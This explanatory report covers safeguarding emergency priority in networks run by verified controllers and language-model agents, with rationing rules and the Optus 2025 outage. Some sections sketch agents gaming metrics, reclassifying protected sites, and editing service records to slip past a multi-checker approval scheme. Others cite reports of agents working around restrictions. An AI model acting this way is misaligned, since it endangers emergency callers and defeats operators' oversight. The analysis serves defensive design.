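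For a neural network that approximates optimal power flow, a monitor could check that each customer's demand is within the verified range and that every line is connected as it is in the model. These checks are easy, and the operator could run the slower conventional program whenever either failed.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a learned model can't provide a sufficient guarantee alone and should run alongside a monitor that checks every input. It also notes that a monitor that rejects every input makes the system safe but useless. Similarly, if a safety envelope excludes all busy evenings and heat waves, the controller will be in fallback mode exactly when priority matters.

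A model monitor can only report that the proof no longer applies. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that earlier methods, including Fulton and Platzer's, give no formal guarantee from that point on. It proposes a first approach to proving safety when engineers don't have a single accurate model at design time.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, a detailed proof about a controller could take a specialist days. AI systems have greatly reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and they are starting to do the same for proofs about controllers.

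*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) combines the language model GPT-5 with KeYmaera X, a proof checker for systems in which software controls a physical process. GPT-5 proposes a proof and KeYmaera X checks it. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again. The researchers tested this on five difficult problems that KeYmaera X's existing automatic methods could not solve, including train brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear power plant.

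The new system proved all five, with at most eight runs and \$24 of language-model use for each. The coolant problem had taken a human expert three days. Without the summaries, the system solved only two.

Kabra and colleagues also had the system work out safety envelopes, which they call control envelopes, and it succeeded for four of the five problems. Such an envelope describes a family of safe controllers. It can contain symbols in place of numbers, so one proof can cover trains of any weight. An operator could let a learning agent choose freely within such an envelope and use the envelope's conditions as a shield.

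*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for barrier functions and similar certificates. A language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a formula for the controller. Automatic solvers then look for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If they can't settle a condition, another language-model agent tries to prove it in Lean, a general-purpose proof checker. The system succeeded on 81 of 105 test problems in a two-and-a-half-hour run.

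The proofs are also stricter than many earlier ones. Older tools often ignored a small region of states or accepted a condition that held only approximately. On the 51 problems that at least one of five such tools could handle, the tools together solved 19, but only 11 of those solutions met the exact conditions. The new system solved 40 of the 51.

These methods can use a language model that makes mistakes, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Doll and Shames are building a Lean library of definitions and theorems about control systems (*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, 2026), so that engineers can reuse them instead of starting from scratch each time.

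So far, proofs have become easier to produce only for small controllers that engineers can write as formulas. Of the 105 systems that Cao and colleagues tested, 80 had fewer than five state variables. The success rate was lower on the new high-dimensional problems, with 8 of 14 solved. The neural network for the 793-bus grid has about 1,000 inputs. For neural networks of that size, engineers still depend on specialized verifiers that give loose bounds.

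### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose an engineer has a complete, machine-checked proof that a network admits every emergency call that fits. Written for a computer, the theorem might be

$$\text{for every call } c: \quad \mathrm{label}(c) = \text{emergency} \;\text{ and }\; c \text{ fits} \;\Longrightarrow\; c \text{ is admitted}$$

A visitor's phone may not recognize the local emergency number and may set up an ordinary call, which the model then labels as ordinary traffic. If the cell is busy, the controller refuses the call to keep its reserve free for emergencies. The theorem is still true because it covers only calls with the emergency label, so a proof checker would find no error.

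The monitors wouldn't raise an alarm either, because the controller took an action that the proof allows and traffic changed as the model predicted. A tighter bound or a faster verifier would not help, since both would concern the same theorem. The controller could satisfy that theorem even if no call were ever labeled an emergency, because it would have no emergency calls to admit.

What the engineer wanted to guarantee concerns people who need help. To get from the theorem to that guarantee, the engineer needs a second statement:

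$$\text{for every call } c: \quad \text{the caller is seeking emergency help} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(c) = \text{emergency}$$

This claim is about phones, number lists and callers' behavior, so it can't be proved mathematically. Engineers have to test it with real phones and update it when a number or a phone's software changes. Stating it as an assumption at least makes clear what they have to test.

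AI-written proofs make this gap more important. Cao and colleagues keep the theorem fixed while the language model works, which stops the model from replacing a hard goal with an easier one but also prevents it from correcting a mistake in the theorem. If a machine can write the proof for \$24, the most valuable human work is deciding what the theorem should say, ideally with help from people who answer emergency calls.

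## What changes when the optimizer is a language-model agent?

The shield for the four-channel cell works because the agent behind it can only admit or refuse an ordinary call, so engineers can list every state that its actions lead to. They can't easily do this for a language-model agent, which reads its goal in words, plans a series of steps, calls software tools and writes configuration commands. If a step fails, the agent can try another way.

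The test environment in *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. It gives an agent only five types of action: read a device's configuration, change it, run a diagnostic command, wait, and submit the result. But "change the configuration" accepts any command the router supports. One command might adjust a route, while another might delete the rule that puts emergency traffic first. A shield that checked only the type of action would treat them the same.

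An agent can also use other controllers as tools. He et al. describe the agent as a layer that decides which optimizer to run, when to apply the result and how much of the network to change. A shield that stops an energy-saving controller from switching off the last cell in an area does nothing if the agent bypasses that controller and sends the command itself. The check therefore has to be at the point where every command arrives.

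Changing the model can change the agent's behavior. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) warns against treating a compressed model as if it differed from the original only in needing less computing power. An operator who has tested the original model still has to test the compressed one.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose an agent is instructed to "always keep two channels free for emergency calls". If the agent changes capacity 300 times a day and follows the instruction 99.99% of the time, it will violate the instruction about 11 times a year. Engineers can estimate that rate by testing, but only for situations like those in the tests.

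The operator can instead program the network function that carries out the command to reject any reserve below two channels. The minimum reserve then holds even if the agent misreads or ignores the instruction. The enforced limit is a hard constraint, while the instruction is not even a soft one because nobody has specified a penalty for breaking it.

An enforced limit works only if the agent has no other way to change the setting. If the agent can log in to the mast's equipment with an engineer's password, its commands bypass the function that would reject them. The operator also has to restrict the agent's access rights.

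In *Symbiotic agents*, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025) of the French institute EURECOM had language-model agents negotiate the data rate for companies that share a network. A numerical program first calculated a range likely to contain the best compromise. The agents received this range as an instruction, not an enforced limit. They were told to bid strictly within it or justify any bid outside it.

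This worked well on average. With GPT-4o, the typical distance from the best compromise fell from 9 megabits per second to 0.6. But an agent with a persuasive argument could still bid outside the range. That may be acceptable in a commercial negotiation, but an operator protecting an emergency reserve would need code that moves any such bid back into the range.

Some designs don't let the model change the network. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026), the model can request logs and propose a change, but a separate system makes the change only after a human operator approves it. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for more autonomy. It acknowledges the objection that a model's mistake could cause a nationwide outage on a network that carries emergency calls. It responds by treating the model's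 output as a proposal, which software checks against logical rules and the 3GPP standards and then tests in a simulation.

Checking against the standards is not enough to protect priority, because they let an operator mark every ordinary connection as not vulnerable to preemption. No ordinary connection could then be preempted, so the operator has to add its own rule against marking them all this way.

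### Meeting the metric at a priority's expense

An agent could use that setting to weaken a priority without breaking a written rule. If the agent's metric counts only calls cut off in progress, choosing the setting improves its score. Emergency calls keep the highest rank, but in the 20-channel cell from the telephone example, the share of them lost in a surge rises from 0.000026% to 15.9%. This is a possibility inferred from the standards, not a reported incident.

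A grid agent could reclassify sites instead. If it had to shorten rotating power cuts in Britain, it might remove a clinic from the protected list because the clinic's two-yearly check was overdue, and the clinic would then be subject to the cuts. In the earlier example with about 600 megawatts protected, taking one 10-megawatt feeder off the list gives each rotating customer about 28 more minutes of power a day. Such reclassification is also only a possibility.

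An agent could also shrink the reserve before anyone needs it. With two channels reserved, the 20-channel cell has more than 18 channels busy only about 0.3% of the time on a normal evening, so an agent looking for unused capacity would correctly report that the reserve is nearly always idle. But releasing it would raise the share of emergency calls lost from 0.0065% to 5.5%. If no emergency call is waiting when the agent makes the change, it has not put anyone ahead of an emergency caller. The effect on lost calls can be calculated, but whether an agent would make this change is speculation.

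Energy saving is a more concrete concern, because operators already automate it. Sharma gives a hypothetical example of an app that switches off an idle cell with the area's only emergency coverage. An agent with more tools could make the cell idle in the first place. It might lower the cell's power, change the settings that move phones to neighboring cells, and then switch the cell off because nobody is using it. Sharma's check for suspicious patterns would not flag this sequence, because it looks for repeated changes to the same setting.

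The agent could also alter the data that a check relies on. Sharma's scheme guards against one version of this by looking up each command's action type instead of trusting the agent's label. But the scheme also depends on data about which services a cell provides. In Sharma's example, switching off a cell scores 13 points, so three independent checkers must all approve. One approves because the cell has no traffic, but the other two refuse because the area would lose emergency coverage.

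Suppose the agent had first changed the cell's record from "emergency" to "mobile broadband". The same action would score 10 points, and the scheme would consult only one checker. If that were the traffic checker, the cell would be switched off. The operator can prevent this by keeping the records where the agent can't edit them. Nobody has reported this happening on a phone network, but researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have documented agents altering records in simulated deployments outside telecoms.

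### Do agents keep to restrictions?

The most relevant tests come from computer networks. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave agents 231 faulty network configurations, the largest with about 200,000 lines. The agent received a list of the rules that the network was breaking, such as "router A must be able to reach this address", and had to repair the configuration. The researchers then checked whether the repair had broken any rule that the network had previously followed. A working emergency priority rule would be among those previously followed, so it would not appear on the agent's list.

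The regression score in this test is the number of newly broken rules as a share of all rules broken before or after the repair. Asadli and colleagues measured it with and without giving the agent a verification program that it could run while working:

| Model | Rules repaired, without verifier | Rules repaired, with verifier | Regression score, without verifier | Regression score, with verifier |
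|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier nearly halved the smaller model's regression score, from 5.6% to 2.9%, and cut GPT-5 mini's by about 70%. GPT-5 mini also repaired fewer rules, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to more cautious editing. Some regressions remained because the agent could submit repairs that the verifier had found faulty. If the verifier had blocked every repair that introduced a new violation, the regression score would have been zero, but the network would also have lost the useful parts of those repairs.

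Both models are small, and stronger ones would probably do better. The rules in this test cover where traffic can go but not which traffic gets priority, so an operator would have to write priority rules for the verifier to check.

Liu and colleagues ran agents 3,840 times on emulated networks and judged the results with hidden tests. Agents built on the best models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied between settings. With weaker models, many failures occurred because the agents departed from the task's specifications, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response, not because they misunderstood the commands.

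Agents also sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and everyday work, and in most of them the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. The cases don't come from telecoms or grid operation, and they don't show how often an agent would behave this way there. But they are a good reason not to rely on an agent to stop when it meets a restriction.

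### Pairing a language model with a numerical controller

Many researchers therefore give the model a limited role. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) concludes that reliability depends critically on the control system around the model, especially once the model can change settings.

In the main design that Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein tested, a simple numerical controller adjusts a service's share of capacity. It measures the gap $e_t$ between the service's target and actual data rates, then changes the share by $K e_t$ percentage points. The language model's only role is to adjust the gain $K$ when the controller takes too many steps to reach the target.

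The researchers tested this on a 5G network in their laboratory, with signal patterns from 78 vehicle journeys. The target was 20 megabits per second:

| Controller | Typical error, megabits per second | Time to reach target, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 | 1,810 |
| Numerical controller, badly tuned | 12.0 | 305 |
| Numerical controller, tuned by hand | 4.5 | 10 |
| Numerical controller with GPT-4o | 4.5 | 8 |
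| Numerical controller with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 4.4 | 8 |
| Numerical controller with Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 21.7 | 228 |

The good hybrids were far better than the language model alone and about as accurate as a controller tuned by an engineer. Their advantage is that nobody has to tune them. But the hybrid that used Gemma 2 had a larger error than the badly tuned controller, so adding a numerical controller doesn't make every model safe.

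A little algebra shows how a bad gain can do harm. If each percentage point of capacity carries $g$ megabits per second, the gap after one step is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - gK)\,e_t$$

The gap shrinks only if $gK$ is between 0 and 2. In the tests, the cell's total data rate fell from 120 to 30 megabits per second where coverage was poor, so $g$ fell from 1.2 to 0.3. A gain $K$ of about 3.3 would be ideal there because it would close the gap in one step. If the gain stayed the same when the vehicle returned to good coverage, $gK$ would be 4, and each step would reverse the gap and triple its size until the share of capacity reached a limit or the model changed the gain. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein let the model choose any positive gain. A hard upper limit of 1.6 on the gain would prevent this instability across the whole range of coverage.

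Even a perfect controller needs another limit to protect emergency calls. Maintaining 20 megabits per second takes 17% of the cell in good coverage and 67% in poor coverage. The controller could use up to 100%, so an operator wanting to keep a fifth of the cell free would have to cap the controller at 80%.

Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, simulated a transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. A language model turns a written policy into a weight for each channel and a total power budget, and a numerical optimizer then divides the power. The software keeps the budget within a fixed range, and after every step the optimizer scales the power down if the total exceeds the budget. The transmitter therefore can't exceed the maximum budget, whatever the model outputs.

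This guarantee doesn't cover individual channels. When the policy was to shut down the three weakest channels, the model set their weights to zero and they carried almost no data. It could do the same by mistake to a channel carrying emergency calls, and the total would still be within the budget. The software averages each new weight with the old one, so a single mistaken zero would only halve the weight, but repeated zeros would bring it close to zero. To protect the emergency channel, an engineer would have to give the optimizer a minimum data rate for it as a hard constraint.

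### Several agents on one network

An operator may use different agents to save energy, balance traffic and keep moving phones connected. He et al. point out that these functions can all adjust the same power levels and capacity, and so can undo each other's changes.

Suppose two neighboring cells are each 40% full. An energy-saving agent switches one off because it is less than half full, and the other rises to 80%. A traffic-balancing agent then switches the first cell back on because its neighbor is more than 70% full. Both cells return to 40%, and the cycle starts again. Each agent follows its own rule, but people in the area keep losing a cell they may need in an emergency. The operator can stop the cycle by letting the energy-saving agent switch off a cell only if its neighbor would stay below 70%.

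Sharma's scheme compares commands that are waiting to run. If two conflict over the same part of the network, it favors the one concerning the more critical service, with emergency service ranked highest. If both concern the same emergency service, it compares their urgency and then the agents' past reliability. But the commands in the example may come minutes apart, so they might never be waiting at the same time.

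The scheme also has an alarm for settings that keep changing back and forth, but its published algorithm keeps a separate history for each agent. In the example, one agent only switches the cell off and the other only switches it on, so neither history shows a reversal. A weaker alarm for frequent changes could still go off. The scheme doesn't yet detect indirect conflicts either, such as one agent switching off a cell while another reduces the power of the neighboring cell meant to cover for it.

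He et al. say that formal proofs of stability are difficult for such networks, so they limit the agents' changes instead. Their agent can make a change only if, among other conditions, the predicted risk of missing a service target, the uncertainty, the number of affected cells and the rate of recent changes are all below set limits. It can also reverse a change that goes wrong. In a simulation, the whole system used 8.83% less capacity on average across three kinds of service. This is an efficiency gain and doesn't measure how well the limits would protect emergency calls.

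### The case for faster repairs

Operators have a safety reason to use agents as well as a financial one, because a fault that blocks emergency calls does less harm if they find it sooner. According to Asadli and colleagues, ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta already use language models in running their networks. Fully agentic systems are less common. Pearce's *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (2026) reports that an industry index found few of them in live telecom networks. Deutsche Telekom's figure of about a minute instead of hours is the time taken to manage a major event, not to repair a fault.

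Language-model agents could substantially reduce the number of failed emergency calls by repairing faults faster. Suppose a network carries a million emergency calls a year, and faults block all emergency calls for a total of ten hours. About 1,140 calls would fail, and agents that halved the repair time would prevent about 570 of those failures. But a single faulty repair that blocked emergency calls for five hours would cancel this gain. Operators might also take longer to notice this failure than an ordinary outage, because data traffic could continue as normal.

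Operators can get part of the benefit with little of this risk, because an agent can diagnose a fault without having permission to change the network. If diagnosis takes 50 minutes of a one-hour repair and an agent cuts that to five, the repair takes 15 minutes, even if engineers approve and carry out the change as before.

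## What happens when protected demand alone exceeds capacity?

A rule that puts protected users ahead of everyone else doesn't settle a conflict between two protected users. Suppose an emergency network has 100 units of capacity. The operator has promised an ambulance dispatch link at least 60 units and a hospital at least 50, and has given the software both promises as hard constraints:

$$x_d \ge 60, \qquad x_h \ge 50, \qquad x_d + x_h \le 100$$

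The first two constraints together require at least 110 units, and the third permits only 100. The operator could meet either guarantee alone, but not both, even after disconnecting every ordinary user. No feasible decision exists, so a faster computer or a better-trained agent wouldn't find one.

### What the software does

Some programs stop when no solution satisfies every constraint. Gurobi's optimization solver, for example, reports the status "infeasible". It can also find a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that dropping any one of them makes the rest feasible. If capacity can meet either of two guarantees but not both, that set would contain both guarantees and the capacity limit. This explains the conflict but gives no reason to drop one guarantee instead of the other.

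A controller that has to act every few seconds can't just return an error when no solution meets all its constraints. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that an infeasible controller can't produce a command, so a second controller has to take over. Engineers usually avoid this by softening the constraints. The controller in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) has a ranked list of permitted relaxations, but if its checks rule them all out, it reports failure and exits.

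Other programs relax something automatically, and the result depends heavily on how they measure the breach. Suppose a fire command channel needs another 30 units, so the three services need 140 in total and will be 40 short. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* offers three measures:

- The sum of the shortfalls is 40 for every division that uses all the capacity and gives nobody more than it needs. The program has no reason to prefer one division to another, so the result is arbitrary.
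- The sum of the squared shortfalls is lowest when each service loses the same amount, about 13.3 units.
- The number of broken promises is lowest when only one service falls short. That can be the dispatch link or the hospital, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

Gurobi's software can then optimize the original objective among the divisions with the smallest breach. If that objective is to minimize cost and the hospital's data is more expensive to carry, the hospital bears the shortfall, so an efficiency metric determines the priority between two protected users. Engineers also have to prevent the program from relaxing the capacity limit. Otherwise its solution can allocate 140 units that don't exist.

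Engineers can instead specify the priority order, as AEMO does with its penalty factors. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) describes a controller that follows such an order without penalties, by solving in stages. It satisfies the first constraint, violates the second as little as possible, and continues down the list. In a test on a simulated car, the constraints had six priority levels: the steering's mechanical limit, the tire limits needed to keep control, the edges of the road, and three obstacles. Reordering the obstacles changed the car's path, and the controller found each solution within its 10-millisecond time step.

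Their method requires at least one decision that meets the first constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita, 2026) also covers cases where no decision does, by first minimizing the violation of the high-priority constraints and then the violation of the others.

Ranking doesn't settle conflicts between demands at the same priority level. If all three emergency services share one level, ranked below the capacity limit, Arnström and Garofalo's standard measure adds up their squared shortfalls, so with equal weights each service again loses 13.3 units. In a mobile network, connections at the same priority level can't preempt each other, so whichever arrives first keeps its capacity.

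### A fictional four-way conflict

*The Wisdom of the Rulebook* (Strassner, 2026), a story published by the North American telecoms standards organization ATIS, describes protected services that together need more capacity than the network has. A pile-up on a highway near the Nevada–California border activates four network slices, all with top priority. The paramedics' link has a delay of 47 milliseconds, when the limit is 10. Fire commanders get 1.2 megabits per second of video capacity instead of 8, the medical helicopter's link loses 12% of its data, and the dispatch system has run out of capacity.

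Three AI components respond. The first proposes giving the paramedics extra radio spectrum. The second checks the rules and reports a "logical stalemate" because no single permitted action satisfies all four services. The third treats the slices as one emergency response. It moves the helicopter's link to a quiet frequency band, which frees capacity for the paramedics and fire commanders, and moves dispatch to FirstNet, the separate responder network, under an existing mutual-aid agreement. All four services recover in under two seconds.

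Strassner calls the scenario "not hypothetical", apparently because he expects such conflicts to become routine, but the crash and the measurements are invented to illustrate a design problem. Other parts of the scenario are real. T-Mobile and Verizon already compete to sell slices to public-safety agencies, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile, Verizon duke it out for 5G public safety slices*.

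The resolution works because the network had spare capacity in other bands, so no service had to be cut. Software should search for such capacity before rationing service. But if the other bands had been full too, the third component's central idea, that all four rules exist to save lives, would not have determined which service to cut. Strassner criticizes fixed priority tables for sacrificing lower-ranked services, but the story offers no alternative for a true shortage.

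During the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the county's public-safety radio system was overloaded by its own users' traffic. It began "throttling", which means giving some users a busy signal to prevent a complete crash, according to Campus Safety's *‘Throttling’ Caused Broward Radio Failures During Parkland Shooting*. The planned replacement would have 39 channels instead of 28 but would still throttle when full. Part of the load came from the school district. Government Technology reported that the district had been told in 2015 to leave the system because it used too much capacity, but was still on it when a task force reviewed the shooting.

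### Dividing 100 units

The table shows how five rules would divide the 100 units among the three services. Dispatch ranks first, then hospital, then fire. For the rule with minimums, suppose they need at least 30, 20 and 10 units, in that order, to keep their most basic functions running.

| Rule | Dispatch (needs 60) | Hospital (needs 50) | Fire (needs 30) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
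| Strict ranking | 60 | 40 | 0 | A higher rank |
| Proportional cuts | 42.9 | 35.7 | 21.4 | A larger claim |
| Minimums, then ranking | 60 | 30 | 10 | A higher minimum |
| As many services as possible | 60 or 20 | 10 or 50 | 30 | A small claim, or several |
| Equal shares, up to each need | 35 | 35 | 30 | Little, if spare capacity is useless |

Under **strict ranking**, the fire commanders get nothing and the hospital gets four-fifths of what it needs. Dispatch, the top-ranked service, also has no reason to limit its claim, because it would get 100 units if it claimed them.

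When the United States ranked military contracts by priority during the Second World War, people competed for the top rating. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how officials rated contracts from A-1 downward, and manufacturers had to complete the higher-rated ones first. An official who rated every contract A-1 couldn't be blamed for a delay, and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ones.

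By mid-1943 the US government was rationing steel, copper and aluminum by fixed amounts instead of by priority rank. The agencies' stated requirements still always exceeded the expected supply, so they may have just competed for larger amounts instead of higher ranks. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the new plan deserves much credit for the growth in war production.

**Proportional cuts** take the same share, 29%, from everyone. This can be the worst rule if services stop working below a certain level. If each needed at least 80% of its claim to function, all three would fail, although the network could have kept two running. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the fire service claimed 60 units instead of 30, it would receive 35.3, more than it needs, and the hospital's share would fall from 35.7 to 29.4.

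**Guaranteed minimums** keep all three services going at a basic level, but the hospital gets 10 units less than it would under strict ranking. Each service also has a reason to overstate its minimum. If the fire service persuaded the operator that its minimum was 30, it would get all 30, leaving dispatch with 50 and the hospital with 20. And if the minimums added up to more than 100, the operator would again have guaranteed more than it could supply.

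**Serving as many as possible** always protects the fire channel, because it is the smallest, and leaves out either dispatch or the hospital. A large user can avoid being left out by registering as several smaller ones. If dispatch registered as six links of 10 units each, the program could serve seven users by choosing those six links and the fire channel, leaving out the hospital. The rule makes more sense for emergency calls that need about the same capacity, because each additional call served is another person getting help.

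**Equal shares** give every user the same amount, except that no user gets more than it asks for. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a paper on shared computing clusters by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, points out that users then gain nothing by asking for more than they need. But the rule doesn't account for how much more dispatch needs than the others, so dispatch loses 25 units.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reaches a less favorable result for equal shares because it deals with money, which a creditor can always use more of. It examines how much making a claim must cost before people claim honestly. Demanding evidence and fining liars discourage false claims but also make honest claims more expensive. Under proportional cuts, honesty is guaranteed only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each falsely claimed dollar costs at least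 a dollar.

The most tolerant rule they found for three claimants first gives each a third of its claim, if there is enough capacity, then makes their losses as equal as possible. It keeps claimants honest if proof costs at most a third of the amount truly claimed and lying costs at least two-thirds of the amount falsely claimed. In the example, it gives dispatch 46.7 units, the hospital 36.7 and the fire channel 16.7.

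Measured use is not reliable proof of need. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that provided dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs just to keep the machines busy. An operator that based emergency allocations on past traffic could give agencies a similar reason to send unnecessary data.

### When a shield has no safe action

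A shield normally replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, so it needs a fallback when no safe action exists. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) works only within a certified set of states. If the system leaves that set, the program ends or restarts the run. This is fine in a simulation, but an operator can't do it during a real emergency.

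One option is to choose the least harmful action. *RECREG* (2026) trains a second policy to be as safe as possible, and the shield uses that policy's actions when it overrides the main policy. But minimizing only the probability of a breach doesn't help when every action is certain to cause one, because leaving the hospital one unit short would count the same as cutting it off. The shield also needs a measure of how bad each breach is, which is another rationing rule.

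Handing control to a person brings in knowledge the software lacks, such as which hospital is receiving the casualties. But the network still has to allocate capacity while that person reads the alert. If it keeps its current settings, the services that connected first keep their capacity. If the hospital and the fire channel were already using 80 units when dispatch asked for 60, dispatch would get only the remaining 20.

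A fixed plan can take effect immediately, even if the optimizer has failed. In the example, it could be a stored rule to serve dispatch first, then the hospital, then the fire channel, each up to its current need. But the ranking may not suit the emergency. During a refinery fire, the fire commanders might need their channel most.

These options work better in sequence. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot four steps to try in order when it has no acceptable action: brake safely, return to the last state that had one, search again more widely, and call a human operator. Stopping an emergency network is itself a failure, so the network has no equivalent of braking. It could start with the fixed plan, then search for spare capacity as in the ATIS story, then alert a person who can change the allocation. The paper also recommends reporting how often the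 robot reaches each step. A network that regularly needed its fixed plan would probably need more capacity rather than a better rule.

### Who should set the order

The best argument for setting the order of priority in advance is that when software has to divide capacity within milliseconds, its designers have already chosen the outcome, even if only by accepting a default measure of shortfall. Publishing the order lets people object to it beforehand and lets a low-ranked hospital buy its own backup. Without an agreed order, the most forceful people may win. In an article on war production, the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) warned that conflicts over deliveries would otherwise go to "the man with the loudest voice".

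The best argument for waiting until a shortage to decide whom to disconnect is that nobody can foresee the circumstances. As Germany prepared for a possible gas shortage in March 2022, its network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2022), declined to draw up a general order of disconnection. It explained that the right decision would depend on many factors, including gas in storage, the weather, demand elsewhere in Europe and how much gas people had saved, but acknowledged that companies understandably wanted certainty for planning. The regulator did have some general measures ready. According to IHK, the German chambers of industry and commerce, one was a proportional cut for larger metered users, which would not have applied to households.

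Making decisions during an emergency also requires clear authority, which London lacked after the bombings of 7 July 2005. The city had a system that could close a mobile network in one area to everyone without a specially enabled phone. At 10:30 that morning, the senior commanders in charge refused the ambulance service's request to use it around Aldgate station. According to the London Assembly, they feared public panic and weren't sure that the right people had the special phones.

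At noon the City of London Police asked the operator O2 to close its network within a kilometer of the station anyway. Their commissioner later said that the officer responsible had not known about the refusal. O2 followed the official checks, which did not include asking the senior commanders, and the network stayed closed to the public until 4:45 p.m. O2 estimated that several hundred thousand attempted calls failed, possibly more than a million. The closure did help some officers, including an inspector who had been unable to reach anyone while at a hospital receiving casualties.

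The London Assembly did not judge whether closing the network was right, but it wanted operators to confirm any request to close it with the senior commanders. The City of London commissioner argued that commanders should be able to activate the system themselves and the group should then review their decisions.

The choice between a published order of priority and human judgement should depend largely on how much time there is. People can use judgement in a gas shortage that develops over weeks, but not when a cell fills up in seconds. For fast conflicts, a published order is the better default, because the alternative is an order that nobody has examined. A named person should still be able to override it, and the software should check that the instruction comes from that person.

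## Who checks that the protection works, and what does the law demand?

Priority rules protect people only if the network follows them, and an operator may not notice when it doesn't. On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls on part of Optus's network failed for nearly 14 hours while ordinary calls went through. The cause was human error in a planned upgrade, not AI. But Optus's measurements didn't show the fault, and they wouldn't have shown it if software had caused it either.

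### The Optus outage of September 2025

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter the traffic passing through a network. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. During the sixteenth, an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody rerouted its traffic first, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the independent review that Kerry Schott led for Optus's board. Engineers had kept the firewall in service during the six previous upgrades of this type. Nokia had chosen instructions from 2022 that left out the rerouting step, and three reviewers didn't notice.

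Ordinary calls recovered almost at once because phones that couldn't reach their usual voice gateway registered with a second one and stayed there. But a phone has to register again for each emergency call, according to passages from the review in EFTM (2025), an Australian technology site. If the usual gateway doesn't answer, the phone's next step depends on its model and on timers in the network. In laboratory tests after the outage, Apple phones that got no answer for 10 to 12 seconds started looking for a 3G network, although Australia no longer had one. Some never connected, and others took 40 to 60 seconds.

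One of those timers, which sets how long an emergency call keeps trying, may have made things worse. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because the regulator was concerned about a Google phone that couldn't reconnect after a failed emergency call. The shorter time was meant to let phones retry sooner. Schott found that this setting was apparently the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since changed it back to 600 seconds.

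The published counts differ. Schott counted 605 emergency callers affected by the outage. Of these, 150 got through, 84 on Optus's own network and 66 by camp-on to a competitor's. The other 455, or 75%, did not. According to Chisholm, Optus told the government on the day that the fault had affected up to 10 calls. A briefing six days later by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, which also handles communications, put the number at 624. Schott's figures are later and separate the callers who got through from those who didn't. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but according to Information Age, Optus later said that police had linked only two to the failed calls.

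### A fault that national totals hid

The upgrade began at about 12:30 a.m. Schott found that both companies' systems raised an alert. Nokia's engineers assumed it was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alert was connected to the upgrade but investigated no further. The engineers who checked the finished upgrade didn't notice that call failures were rising. Five customers phoned Optus to say they couldn't reach the emergency service, but its call center didn't pass the warnings on. Optus didn't grasp how serious the fault was until about 1:30 p.m., when another customer made contact. It then stopped the upgrade, and emergency calls worked again.

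In statements later released by the Department of Infrastructure, Optus said that national call volumes had shown no sign of a problem and that there had been no alarm for failed emergency calls. The missing alarm is consistent with Schott's finding if the alerts were about equipment. Telstra, which answers all of Australia's emergency calls under a government contract, saw nothing unusual either. It learned of the outage from Optus's press conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

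A little arithmetic shows why. Telstra's call center receives about 32,000 emergency calls a day, or 1,333 an hour on average. The fault removed about 33 an hour. If calls arrive independently, the hourly total typically varies by about its square root:

| What the monitor counts | Usual calls per hour | Calls per hour during the fault | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency calls in Australia | 1,333 | 1,300 | 37 |
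| Emergency calls on the affected part of Optus | 43 | 11 | 7 |

In the national total, the drop is smaller than the random variation. On the affected part of the network, it is about five times as large as the variation, so an hourly count there could have revealed the drop in the first hour or two, even with less traffic at night. Optimizing software scored on the national total would also have had almost no incentive to avoid the fault.

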